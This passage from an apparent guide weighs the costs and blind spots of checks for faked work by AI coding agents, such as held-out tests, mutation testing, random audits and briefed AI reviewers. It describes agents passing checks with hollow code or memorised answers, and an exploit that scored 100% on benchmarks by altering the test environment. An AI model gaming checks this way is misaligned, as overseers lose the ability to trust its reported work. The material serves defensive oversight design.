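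| Property-based tests | About $2.20 per feature (M) | Under $1 of computing (J) | 10–30 minutes per property (J) | Memorised answers, rules for one user (J) | Hollow code that satisfies a weak property (J) | An invalid input or an unjustified property (M) |
| Demonstrations | 1 hour to list user tasks (J) | $15–30 per test with an agent (M) | 30–60 minutes if a person does it (J) | Dead controls, unused components (M) | Rare inputs, security holes (J) | A working control with an unexpected label (J) |
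| Random deep audits | 1 hour to write the selection script (J) | $600–1,000 when selected (J) | 6–10 hours when selected (J) | Most fakes in the selected milestone (J) | Fakes in every other milestone (J) | An ordinary bug that looks deliberate (J) |
| Briefed reviewers | 1–2 hours to write the briefing (J) | $15–25 with agents (M) | 10–30 minutes to check the findings (J) | 87% of false claims in reports (M) | Hollow code that looks like weak engineering (M) | A true claim without direct evidence (M) |

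The entry for briefed reviewers combines figures from two systems. The price is for Anthropic's general bug reviews, while the 87% comes from FaithDetector, which compared reports with logs. A briefing that covers both code and logs might cost more.

Most of the human-time entries are estimates, which is the biggest weakness in any cost comparison. At $100 an hour, 30 minutes spent reading an AI reviewer's findings costs more than the review itself. A team can improve on the table by recording how long people spend on each alarm over a few milestones.

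### Which checks fail together

A second check adds most when it catches fakes that the first misses. Held-out tests, property-based tests and demonstrations all run the product, but they depend on the same specification. If the specification omits download links, a service that leaks deleted documents through those links could pass all three. If one agent writes all the checks, a single misreading of the specification can affect all of them. Mutation testing wouldn't expose either problem, because it treats the delivered program as correct.

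AI reviewers that read code or logs can make the same mistakes. In the TRACE benchmark, the models unanimously but wrongly flagged 3.5% of the sound sessions that Deshpande and colleagues analysed. Even three independent reviewers would each have to flag about a third of all sound work to reach that rate, so the mistakes were probably related. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than its individual accuracy suggests, and a vote among several doesn't remove every false alarm.

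Almost any automated check can fail if the builder controls the environment where it runs. *Veritas* cites an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official checkers ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, and relied on the output.

A sensible design pairs a check that runs the delivered product on a clean machine with a review of the code and the log. SWE-Marathon graded some product-building tasks with both ordinary tests and an agent that operated the finished product. The lower of the two scores counted, so a broken interface failed the task even if every ordinary test passed.

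If the lower of the two scores counts, either check can stop faked work on its own, but it can also block honest work. With five independent checks that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, 23% of honest milestones would trigger at least one alarm.

### What to run every time

Held-out tests, property-based tests and a text search for markers cost little to rerun, so they belong at every checkpoint. For milestones of ordinary size, a team can usually also afford an AI reviewer with a briefing and an agent that performs one important user task. In the document service, these might cost $20 and $22 per milestone, or $420 for all ten. Auditing each milestone with a 10% chance, at $600 per audit, would cost more, averaging $600 over the ten milestones.

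Mutation testing fits between these. The team can mutate the code that handles access and deletion whenever that code changes, and a random sample of the remaining code when someone rewrites the tests. Demonstrations by a person can also be occasional, unless the agent can't perceive the result, as with music.

Running the quickest checks first is a common way to save reviewers' time. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), which collects coding tasks in several languages, runs automatic checks on every change and sends human reviewers only the tasks that pass. This saves a lot of time when many submissions are poor. In the example with 1,000 milestones, however, the quick review removes only 60, which leaves 940 for people to audit. Most of the time saved at such a checkpoint has to come from auditing only a sample of the milestones that pass.

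Gabor and colleagues suggest another order, in which held-out tests run first and an AI judge examines the solutions they flag. In EvilGenie, only 14 of the 462 solutions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, so the judge would have had little to read. But it would never have seen the partial solutions that passed both the visible and held-out tests. For a large milestone, the reviewer should also read some of the work that passes.

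### Small, critical and vague milestones

A small milestone may cost less to build than to check. If an agent needs $10 to add a filter to the document list, spending $42 on a review and a demonstration is excessive. The team can run the tests on every milestone and have a reviewer examine five small ones together. The combined change may still be short enough to read in full, and AI judges have done best on changes that short. The group review should also include tests that use several of the new features at once.

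For safety-critical work, a very high cost per catch can be acceptable. If other checks have reduced the share of fakes to 0.4%, a $600 audit that detects 90% of them costs about $167,000 per catch. That is still worthwhile if each missed fake would cause $1 million of damage. Sion and April point to DO-178C, a standard for aviation software that requires more verification and more independence where failures would be more serious. They suggest a team could require its tests to kill every mutant of an access check but accept a few example tests for a formatting tool. In the document service, that would mean a separate test writer and an audit of every milestone that changes who can read a document.

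Work that is hard to specify needs different checks because it may have no clear correct answer to test against. In *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, an AI judge opens the delivered files, recalculates values and gives a verdict on each written criterion. It doesn't accept the builder's final message as evidence of what a file contains. The judge gets up to 90 seconds per criterion, with a minimum of 40 minutes in total, so it would have about 40 minutes to check the 27 criteria for Anthropic's level editor.

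Independent review can help with visual work too. In the same comparison of 17 designs, Zhang and colleagues asked people who didn't know how each program had been checked to judge games, product configurators and other interactive programs. They preferred programs reviewed by an independent critic to the originals by a net 13 to 24 points. Telling the builder at the start to check its own work produced a net preference of −3 points.

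For such milestones, a reviewer should separate failures that anyone can confirm from matters of taste. A button that does nothing is much stronger evidence of unfinished work than a layout that one reviewer dislikes, given that the experts in GDPval disagreed 29% of the time. When the objection is a matter of taste, getting a second opinion takes less work than treating the builder's whole project as suspect.
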